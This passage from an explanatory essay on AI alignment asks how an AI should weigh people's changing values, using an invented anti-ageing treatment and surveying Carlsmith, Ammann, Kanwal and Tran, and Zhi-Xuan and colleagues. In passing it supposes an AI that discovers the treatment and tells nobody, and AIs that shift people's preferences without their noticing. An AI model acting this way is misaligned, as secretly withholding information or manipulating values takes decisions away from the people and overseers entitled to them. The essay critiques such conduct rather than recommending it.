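Joe Carlsmith raised a more general problem in a 2021 essay on the limits of idealised values. There are many ways to idealise a person, and they may lead to different values. For example, one version of the overseer might read philosophy alone for fifty years, while another might raise six more children. Asking which process her idealised self would choose does not help, because we would already need to have chosen a process to know which self to ask. Carlsmith thinks people may eventually have to choose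 what to value, with no hidden answer to find, though he doesn't conclude that reflection is pointless.

The overseer's idealised judgment is therefore harder to forecast than her later approval. The real overseer will turn 85 and say what she thinks, but nobody can check a prediction about her idealised self. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to hold back where people's extrapolated wishes diverged or were too uncertain. If those wishes diverged over ageing, everyone would continue to grow old, including those whose extrapolated selves would have wanted the treatment.

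### Judging the change instead of the verdict

Another approach is to look at how people's values change and set aside whether they approve at the end. In a 2023 series of essays, the AI researcher Nora Ammann tried to say what makes a change of values legitimate. In her view, much depends on whether the person can examine, question and resist the change while it is happening. A student who comes to agree with her teachers after arguing with them for three years has changed legitimately. The change is probably not legitimate when someone's values shift because a recommender system has learned, without his noticing, what keeps him watching.

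The advantage is that people can check much of this at the time, without knowing what the overseer will conclude. They can see whether she had accurate information, whether she could say no and whether anyone was hurrying her. Ammann also warned that an AI could push people into illegitimate changes or prevent legitimate ones. An AI that discovered the treatment and told nobody would be preventing a legitimate change, since people would go on accepting death partly out of ignorance that they had a choice. If the AI holds the treatment back, it should at least tell people that the treatment exists.

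A fair process can still end in a terrible verdict. A worldwide release of the treatment also fits the test badly, because the overseer could argue about it for years beforehand but could not resist its effects on her own life once everyone around her had stopped ageing. People born afterwards could not defend the older values, because they would never have held them.

*Constructive Alignment*, by Kanwal and Tran, turns some of these ideas into constraints on an AI, including that it should not make people's factual beliefs less accurate when those beliefs affect what they want. This would let an AI treat Bob's conspiracy videos differently from Diana's exercise nudges, which need not mislead her. In the ageing case, it would rule out winning people over with false promises, but people could also come to love agelessness without any false beliefs.

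Another constraint limits how far the AI may shift someone's preferences from the path they would have followed under some baseline policy. In the invented ratings, the overseer at 85 rates release 9 if the system released the treatment and 3 if it did not. The gap is

9 − 3 = 6

If the limit is 5, the gap between releasing the treatment and holding it back is too large, so the AI is not allowed to choose whichever of the two isn't the baseline. The formula counts the influence of every policy except the baseline, which the designer has chosen as normal.

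Kanwal and Tran recognise that the baseline depends on context, and suggest that for an AI teacher it may be a human tutor. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention works badly when people's current path involves addiction, discrimination or violence. The overseer's question is close to asking whether ageing belongs on that list. Changing people slowly does not help either. Kanwal and Tran present one of their limits as a cap on the speed of change, but their formula caps the size of the gap at each moment, so a gap of 6 breaks a limit of 5 even if it took forty years to appear.

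Their approach also depends on forecasting. To measure the gap, the system has to predict the overseer's values under both policies. It must also ensure that she does not regret the result by the values she holds at the end, which requires a forecast of her later judgment. They also want an AI that is unsure of someone's values to preserve her ability to shape her own future. This is sensible advice for a chatbot that is helping someone choose a degree. In the case of ageing, it gives reasons both for and against the treatment, which would give the overseer many more years in which to change course but might leave her in a society where hardly anything changed.

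### Working within a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that a general-purpose AI should aim at anyone's preferences, because preferences change over time and differ between contexts. They propose that each AI system follow standards that suit its social role, such as the role of a good assistant. Everyone with a stake in the role would negotiate those standards. There would be many systems with different jobs and limits, rather than one powerful system serving the combined preferences of humanity.

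In human professions, being able to predict that someone will approve of an action doesn't always give you the authority to take it. A pharmacist may be certain that a customer will thank her for a stronger drug, but she still isn't allowed to dispense it without a prescription, because the decision isn't hers. Similarly, an AI working as a medical researcher might develop a treatment, test it on volunteers and publish every result, including the bad ones, then leave governments to decide whether anyone may use it. It would have to predict side effects, but not what people will value in 2126.

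Of these proposals, this one best keeps an AI from acting on a guess about people's future gratitude, but it is less helpful to the people who then have to make the decision. Drug regulators ask whether a medicine is safe and effective for patients, and it isn't their job to decide whether a society should stop ageing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want stakeholders to agree on the standards, but the people with the most at stake may be those who will live in the ageless world. They cannot take part in the negotiations, so the standards will reflect the values of people who expect to grow old.

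Even an AI that stays within its role can change the world. Once a research system publishes a formula that works, rich patients will want the treatment, some country will probably license it, and neighbouring countries will find it hard to keep refusing.
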